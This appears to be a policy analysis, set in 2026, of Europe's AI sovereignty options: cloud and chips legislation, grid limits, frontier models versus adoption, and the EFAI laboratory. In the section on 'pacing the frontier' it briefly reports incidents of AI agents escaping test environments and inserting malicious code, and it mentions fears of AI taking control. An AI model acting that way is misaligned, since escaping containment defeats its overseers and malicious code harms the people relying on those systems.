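Public consultation on the draft rules closed on 15 November, and the final rules were still to come. Exporters already have to register some transfers. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba and ByteDance were discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The draft is milder than those limits, so Europe has reason to prepare alternatives, but China has not cut off Europe's access.

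### The technological sovereignty package

The Commission presented its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before the order to Anthropic, in response to earlier events. ABC News' *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI* (2026) cites the case of the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft has denied cutting off services to the court as a whole. In another case, a 2025 dispute over control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, interrupted supplies of simple chips that European carmakers needed.

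The package includes a second Chips Act, which would reduce the paperwork for building chip plants, and a strategy for open-source software. The most important part for AI services is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which addresses the shortage of computing capacity and the reliance on foreign cloud providers.

The Commission wants to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years, ABC News reports, which would mean between 2031 and 2033 if counted from June 2026. This goal may be the origin of the target NewsIreland.EU reported, which is 15% of the world total by 2030. Until an official document confirms the 15% target, tripling capacity is the better-supported goal.

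The Commission would use public purchasing to reduce reliance on foreign providers. The act would create four "Union assurance levels" for the sovereignty of cloud services, and public bodies would have to assess the risks of the services they use. Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement preference margin* (2026) also lists a preference margin among the act's measures. Such a margin generally lets a buyer accept a favoured bid that costs slightly more. With a 10% margin, for example, a European company bidding €109 million could win a contract over an American company bidding €100 million, and taxpayers would pay the extra €9 million.

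The act may do less for European providers than this suggests. Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso of the research group Open Future, concludes in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the act is "likely to preserve the status quo". They argue that the Commission treats dependence mainly as a question of information security, although a very secure service can still come from a foreign company that has to obey its own government. They also object that a legal threshold, contributing to "the preservation of public order", is too narrow for much of what public bodies do.

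The act is still a proposal that both the Parliament and the Council must pass. The European Parliamentary Research Service listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament were pressing to go further in reducing such dependence.

### Owning the chain, holding critical points or choosing partners

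Europe could try to own every layer of the technology, from mines to models. The EuroStack campaign, a group of European technology companies and experts, comes closest to this. A 2025 report associated with it called for about €300 billion of investment over ten years. France is the most sympathetic of the large governments, and Emmanuel Macron wants European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers at home. On 3 December, the day after his technology meeting in Paris, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that he had again urged Europe to keep up with the United States and China.

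A complete European supply chain for AI would protect against almost any cut-off by foreign suppliers, but €500 billion would not pay for it. The leading chip makers alone budgeted about four fifths of that for four years of investment, and they already had the necessary experience. Even Mistral AI, the French company most often cited as an example of European sovereignty, uses Nvidia chips in its own data centre near Paris.

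A cheaper option is for Europe to control a few parts of the AI supply chain that other countries cannot do without. António Costa's goal of making Europe a leading player in certain key areas of AI fits this approach. Europe could, for instance, protect ASML and its suppliers, and invest in chip research or power equipment, where it already has strong companies. This relies on deterrence, so other governments must believe that Europe would respond if they cut off its access. It would not have helped a European company that lost access to Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June.

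Ireland favours openness to trusted partners. Its AI minister, Niamh Smyth, said in 2025 that Europe could shape its digital future "on our own terms" while staying open to the partners that had contributed to its success, NewsIreland.EU reports. Ireland has an interest in protecting the American technology companies based there, but other governments share its view, and smaller countries could not build most of these layers themselves.

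Virkkunen described the June package in terms closer to Ireland's position than the word "sovereignty" might suggest, saying Europe wanted to avoid risky dependence on "single dominant suppliers, one company or one third country". The Commission's Joint Research Centre similarly defines digital sovereignty as strategic independence combined with openness to global networks.

Having several partners works well where there are alternative suppliers. Australia and Canada can supply some raw materials, and Japan and South Korea make chip equipment and memory. It works badly for AI chips, because Nvidia, AMD and Google are all American and rely heavily on Taiwan's TSMC. Buying from all three protects a customer against high prices or a failure at one company, but not against an American export ban or a war over Taiwan.

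With a budget of this size, Europe would probably have to treat the layers of the AI supply chain differently. It could afford its own cloud services and data centres, defend its position in chipmaking equipment, and buy raw materials and memory from several countries. It would still depend on the United States and Taiwan for advanced AI chips well into the 2030s. Large stockpiles of these chips would offer only short-term protection because the chips lose value quickly.

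### The dispute over European preference

Governments disagree most openly about whether EU money should go only to European suppliers. France wants strict rules favouring European suppliers in the defence part of the European Competitiveness Fund. Twelve countries, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, oppose them, according to Euractiv's *Douze pays s'opposent à la volonté française d'une préférence européenne*. In a joint paper, they call openness to outside participants an important signal to allies.

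Those 12 countries have about half of the EU's population, enough to block rules in a qualified-majority vote if they considered them too strict. Their paper concerns defence, where many of them buy American equipment and want to keep American protection. Some may accept stronger preferences for European cloud services, but France cannot assume that they will.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the cloud act discriminatory and warns that it risks fragmenting the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). The association has a stake because its members would lose public contracts, but European cloud companies would also struggle to sell across borders if each government interpreted the rules differently.

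The answer depends partly on which companies count as European. American providers have set up European subsidiaries with local staff and separate data centres. Amazon opened such a cloud service in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. These services may keep data in Europe and protect against some technical failures. It is less clear whether they would withstand an order from the US government, because the American parent still owns the subsidiary and supplies much of the technology.

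Strict rules favouring European providers would give them the customers they need to grow. In the meantime, hospitals and public offices might have to pay more or use less capable services, and the United States could retaliate. Looser rules would avoid most of these problems, but American companies could then win much of the new spending. Governments could ease this trade-off by applying strict rules only to services that must keep running during a political crisis, such as tax systems and emergency communications.

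### Power and grid connections

Even a fully financed data centre cannot open without electricity. Ember, an energy think tank, reported in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's traditional hubs, including Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Dublin, waited seven to ten years on average for a grid connection. Construction takes two or three years. A high-voltage line can take most of a decade because the grid operator has to obtain permits and deal with objections along the route.

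Across the EU, the amount of electricity is less of a problem. Ten gigawatts of data centres would use about 88 terawatt-hours a year, around 3% of the EU's consumption. France alone exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024. But its neighbours already use that electricity, and a surplus in France does not help a site in Frankfurt or Dublin if the local power lines are full.

Data centres in Ireland have grown faster than the grid. They used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. Under rules from December 2025, large new centres must provide enough generation or storage to cover their own demand. Ireland can therefore support openness to American companies in EU policy even though it has little room for their new data centres.

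Money can help with parts of the problem by paying for power lines, transformers and batteries. But the Commission estimates that Europe's grids need about €1.2 trillion of investment by 2040, more than twice von der Leyen's figure for AI. Manufacturers of transformers and gas turbines also have long waiting lists, so a higher budget for data centres could lengthen the waits and raise prices without adding much capacity in the first few years.

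The quickest solution is to build where power is already available, such as in northern Sweden, in parts of Spain or near French nuclear plants. These places work well for training models, which doesn't require a fast response to users. Operators can also accept a flexible connection, which lets the grid company reduce their supply for a few hours a year when demand is highest. Both options may conflict with governments' wish for a gigafactory in their own country.

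Data centres could also make Europe's energy supply more dependent on foreign countries. An operator who cannot wait for a grid connection may install gas turbines, and the United States now provides more than half of the EU's liquefied natural gas. Solar power needs no fuel, but most panels come from China. China's draft rules from October cover 12 solar technologies, including methods for making polysilicon, the main raw material for panels. Under those rules, Europe could probably still buy the panels but would find it harder to learn how to make them cheaply.

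## Should Europe build its own frontier models or concentrate on using AI?

Europe can do some of both, because the data centres that would take much of the money can either train European models or run models from elsewhere. It is harder to decide how good Europe's own models need to be. Fallback models about a year behind the leaders look affordable, but matching the leaders would cost far more than European governments and companies have committed. Ursula von der Leyen has spoken in favour of both using AI and building it, and in September 2026 she backed a call for the leading AI companies to slow down.

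### Von der Leyen's September speech and her Dublin statement

In her State of the Union address on 16 September, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to be among "the ones who draw the greatest value from it". According to Soares and Jahangir, she said European companies could excel at using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving vehicles. Eight weeks later, in Dublin, she named frontier models among the large investments Europe was missing.

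Von der Leyen's emphasis had shifted before. In February 2025 she said that global leadership in AI was "still up for grabs", but that Europe should build on its own strengths and not copy others (AI News, *AI race is far from over*). That September she told the Parliament that "a European AI is crucial for our independence" (quoted in Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *New Europe must emerge*). In June 2026, five days after the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, she told G7 leaders that Europe and the United States had to be "strong partners in AI" (The Sun Daily, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, 2026).

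Von der Leyen's September and Dublin statements are compatible if she wants European models that are good enough to fall back on, while businesses use the best model available anywhere. That would also fit the September speech's main theme of independence. "The fate of Europe must remain in the hands of Europeans," von der Leyen (2026) said in *State of the Union 2026 Address*. The two statements conflict only if she wants European models to match the best American ones, which is unclear from reports of the Dublin statement.

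Two weeks before the speech, France and the Netherlands had asked for more than adoption, calling for "targeted European action on frontier AI model development and access", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026). Access could mean an agreement that guarantees Europeans the use of American models, which would be much cheaper than developing equivalents.

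### How many European companies use AI?

Von der Leyen's figure of 37% suggests that Europe is not far behind in using AI. In August she had said that European businesses were adopting it "at a similar pace to their American competitors", according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). Both statements match a 2025 European Investment Bank survey, which found that 37% of EU firms and 36% of American firms used generative AI.

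Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports much lower AI use, at 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Eurostat counts every firm equally, while the bank gives more weight to firms that contribute more to the economy, and large firms use AI more often.

Weighting firms by output can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Suppose ten large firms produce half of an economy's output and 90 small firms produce the other half. If eight of the large firms and 18 of the small ones use AI, the rate is 26% when every firm counts equally and 50% when firms are weighted by output.

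Neither method measures how much a company does with AI. A firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI to run a production line. The bank's survey also found that American firms used AI in more parts of their business. Europe may therefore have caught up in how many firms use AI but not in how much they gain from it.

### The envoy's blueprint and its deadline of 12 to 18 months

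The most detailed official case for concentrating on using AI comes from Jim Hagemann Snabe, von der Leyen's special envoy for industrial AI. On 30 November he gave her *Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity*, a set of recommendations he calls a blueprint. He had planned a conventional report for March 2027 but brought the work forward because AI was advancing quickly.

Snabe names six sectors where AI could do the most for Europe: health, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. He proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps to take within 12 months, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). He also wants simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing.

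He wants Europe to build AI as well as use it. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports that he recommends a European design house for chips, and European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity. He also recommends raising Europe's share of the world's AI compute from under 5% to 15% by 2030. This recommendation is very probably the source of the 15% figure that NewsIreland.EU described as an EU target, but the Commission has promised only to review it. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes the whole document as non-binding.

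The warning that attracted the most attention was that Europe has about 12 to 18 months. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) presented this in its headline as the time left to catch up. In the passage B.T. quotes, Snabe makes the more modest claim that Europe has that long to create momentum and direction, so that it can be a leader in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. The period is his team's judgement, and neither outlet reports a calculation behind it.

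The period ends between November 2027 and May 2028, counting from the day he presented it. The next long-term budget starts in January 2028, and the first gigafactories will probably open in the second half of 2028. If Snabe is right about the urgency, most of the EU money under discussion will arrive too late to help, and Europe will have to rely on faster measures such as changing rules, sharing data and buying AI services with existing budgets.

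Snabe's appointment has drawn criticism because he chairs Siemens, a German industrial company that sells AI for factories and stands to gain from a policy centred on industrial use. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, reports that von der Leyen appointed him weeks after Siemens had helped to roll back parts of the AI Act. In its notice *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission had already said that it had checked for conflicts of interest and found none, and that Snabe would work unpaid until 31 March 2027 and suspend his roles at Google Cloud and the American software company C3.ai.

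### Cost, distance and industrial data

Cost is the simplest argument against trying to match the leaders. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, not including researchers' pay. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly expected to spend $17 billion more than it earned in 2026. A European company with the same shortfall would need about €15 billion a year from investors or taxpayers. Over the seven years of the next long-term budget, that would come to more than €100 billion, about a fifth of the €500 billion, and the company might still fail.

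Being late also reduces what a developer can earn. The price of using a model of a given quality has fallen very quickly, because newer models do the same work more cheaply. A company that reaches today's best level a year from now will compete with several others that already offer the same quality for less. Snabe considers Europe "far behind" the United States and China in developing AI but thinks Europe can still gain a great deal from using it.

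Europe's advantage, on this view, is its industrial data. Developers trained language models largely on internet text, which contains little about how a turbine wears out or why a paint line produces faults. European manufacturers have decades of records of such problems and could use them to adapt a general model to their own work. But thousands of companies hold the data in different formats, and many regard it as a trade secret. An American AI company can also offer to buy the data or work with the manufacturer directly, so a European supplier may not benefit.

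Snabe argues in the blueprint that "the winner will not be the region with the most powerful AI" but the society that is best at using it responsibly. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers some historical support in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), where he argues that the United States overtook Britain in the late 19th century by spreading new manufacturing methods through its whole economy, while Germany led in chemicals but gained less. The comparison with AI is weakened by the fact that a manufacturer who had bought a foreign machine tool could keep using it whatever the seller's government decided, whereas a company that rents a model over the internet can lose access overnight.

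### What European models would protect

The American order of June 2026 showed that a government can withdraw access to AI models, but not that Europe needs a model as good as the best. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so European customers lost only the difference between the best models and the next best. A European model a year behind the leaders would probably have been worse than the models those customers could still use. Such a model would be far more valuable if a foreign government cut off all its companies' models at once.

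Cybersecurity is an exception, because a defender with a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger one can find. It therefore makes sense that Snabe chose cybersecurity as a use for European models, though they would have to be very good to provide real protection.

Supporters of building European models also want to keep more of the profits in Europe. Von der Leyen has said the value created in Europe "must also be retained here for Europe", NewsIreland.EU reports. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned in August that Europe risked becoming a spectator that sends its skilled workers abroad and pays a high price for American or Chinese AI, according to The National.

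How much of AI's value leaves Europe depends on the price of the models. Suppose a European factory saves €10 million a year by using an American model and pays €1 million a year for it. Europe keeps €9 million, so switching to a European supplier would gain it at most another €1 million. If the American company had no competitors, it could raise its price to €8 million, and Europe would keep only €2 million.

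A weaker European model could prevent most of that increase. If it saved the factory €7 million and cost €1 million, the factory would gain €6 million by using it. The American company could then charge no more than €4 million before the factory switched. The European model would therefore protect even customers who never use it from higher prices. But competition between American companies, or free Chinese models, could also keep prices down, at no cost to European taxpayers.

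Arthur Mensch, the Mistral chief executive who spoke to the leaders in Dublin, has also made a cultural argument, telling The New York Times in 2024 that AI models shape how people understand the world and that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways. Mistral earns money from this concern, but it is a reasonable one for schools, public services and the media. Addressing it requires control over how a model answers, which a developer can partly achieve by adapting an existing open model.

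Relying on use alone could also leave Europe short of skills, because companies that only rent models may not develop people who can adapt, test or replace them. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier builds on itself. She said Europe "does not need to win the scaling race" but does need enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep an advantage in applying AI.

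### EFAI, the new research laboratory

The leaders and companies who met at the Tech Creators summit in Paris on 2 December chose something between the two strategies. They launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission.

EFAI will look "beyond large language models", the technology behind today's chatbots, according to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office. EFAI is meant for research that takes too long for venture capital and needs too much computing and engineering for universities. The founders also want it to keep leading researchers in Europe and produce start-ups.

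The laboratory would start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of seed money over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and the American chip designer AMD. AMD's involvement gives a project for European sovereignty an American backer, but it could also give the laboratory an alternative to Nvidia.

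Participating countries also plan to provide 100 million chip-hours of computing a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly half of the JUPITER supercomputer. At an illustrative price of €2 per chip-hour, the computing would be worth €200 million a year.

This is a useful amount for research. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, so EFAI could train three models of that size each year if it did nothing else. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed only 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model the same year, not counting earlier experiments. But xAI's Memphis site already had more than 17 times EFAI's planned capacity in 2025.

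To beat the leaders, EFAI would have to find a better method, because it cannot win by training larger versions of the same kind of model. Public research laboratories have sometimes found better methods, but nobody can schedule a breakthrough, and companies with more computing power could quickly copy one that EFAI published openly. Europe would still gain knowledge and trained researchers. But EFAI is much less dependable protection against losing access to American models than a company that already has a working model, such as Mistral.

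### The industry appeal in Paris

At the same summit, Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens called for large AI projects and better computing infrastructure. The Élysée published the text on the French president's website as the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). It is unrelated to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, which concerns AI testing and incident reporting.

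ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Europe had had enough reports and should start acting. *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he announced eight projects that the companies would develop over the coming months. Snabe's plan for a chip design centre, paid for by private companies, has support at the summit. The centre would design chips for robots, weapons, aircraft and cars, and aims to have its first designs by 2028. That is fast, since even a start-up usually needs three to five years for its first chip.

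The projects could supposedly add €150 billion a year to Europe's economic output between 2030 and 2035, or about 0.8% of the EU's current output. That would be a large return on almost any plausible investment, but the estimate is hard to assess without a finished funding plan to compare it with.

Most of the eight companies would mainly use AI or supply equipment for it. Mistral is the only one whose business is developing general-purpose models. The companies' appeal therefore supports industrial AI and computing more than it supports a European rival to OpenAI. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) nevertheless presented the appeal as an attempt to "win the AI race".

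### Von der Leyen's call to "pace the frontier"

Talk of winning a race is in tension with another part of von der Leyen's September speech, in which she warned that AI could enable hacking on a new scale and that models able to improve themselves posed growing dangers. She cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code. She said that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down on self-improving models and that Europe should be equally clear.

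Her phrase "pace the frontier" came from an essay Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published four days earlier. Amodei urged rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and to seek an exemption from American competition law so they could coordinate. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely.

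Von der Leyen promised to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support these efforts. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) also includes this plan. She gave no date and did not name the companies. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute criticised the speech for copying Amodei's language "almost wholesale".

Geoffrey Hinton, the leaders' other guest in Dublin, has gone further than von der Leyen in warning about AI. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. In December 2024 he told the BBC that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. He mainly argues that people have almost no experience of controlling something more intelligent than themselves, and that companies competing for profit will not put enough effort into learning how. He has suggested that companies use about a third of their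 computing power for safety research.

His argument leaves room for European investment, depending on its purpose. A data centre that helps hospitals read scans adds little to the danger he describes, but a laboratory racing to develop systems more intelligent than people increases it, whether in California or Paris.

### Would European frontier capacity make AI safer?

European capacity could help regulators test the most powerful models. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, but officials can use these powers well only if they have access to people who know how developers build and train the models. Public computing would also let independent researchers run large experiments without an AI company's permission.

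Britain's experience suggests that a government can test frontier models without building its own. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading American models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements. It needed skilled staff, money and the developers' cooperation. Europe could build up a similar institute for a very small part of €500 billion.

Hinton has also proposed that countries set up linked research institutes to study how to keep advanced AI from wanting to take control. He thinks even rivals could share these methods, because no government wants to lose control to a machine and sharing them need not reveal how to make AI more capable. EFAI's non-profit status and computing time would suit that kind of research if its founders made it a priority.

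Supporters of European models can add that a government with its own developers can offer, in negotiations, to slow them down if others do the same. The EU can already restrict what American companies sell in Europe, but it has much less influence over what they develop and use internally.

The same capacity would also make an agreement harder to reach, because one more group of companies would have to accept it. If the leading American companies slowed down while European companies sped up to close the gap, the American companies would have less reason to keep waiting. Europe would also gain commercially if its competitors paused, so American officials could easily dismiss its safety arguments as self-interest. Some already object that slowing down would give China an advantage.

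Companies that are behind may be tempted to save time on testing. Snabe's short deadline and his call for simpler rules could add to that temptation, although he also wants certification and responsible use. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses the Commission of praising guardrails while working with the industry to weaken the EU's digital rules.

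Openness creates another conflict, between sovereignty and safety. Mistral releases many of its models for anyone to download, and EFAI intends to practise open science. This gives European users control and lets independent researchers study the models. Hinton opposes releasing the largest models openly because criminals can adapt them and the developer can't take them back. The danger is small for models well behind the frontier and grows as they get closer to it. Open release best protects sovereignty, but it could become the riskier policy if Europe's models succeed.

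These risks depend heavily on the size of the effort. With about 11,400 chips, EFAI is unlikely to speed up the global race by scale alone. The whole €500 billion could buy roughly ten gigawatts of data centres, which would be enough for several frontier developers. The effect on safety would then depend on who used the data centres and on what terms.

Governments could set those terms before they pay, for example by giving public computing time for frontier training only to developers who accept outside testing and agree to join any pause that the leading companies observe. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, thinks the EU still lacks clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also wants a credible plan for what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. If Europe builds frontier models,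 that plan will need to cover its own developers as well as American ones.
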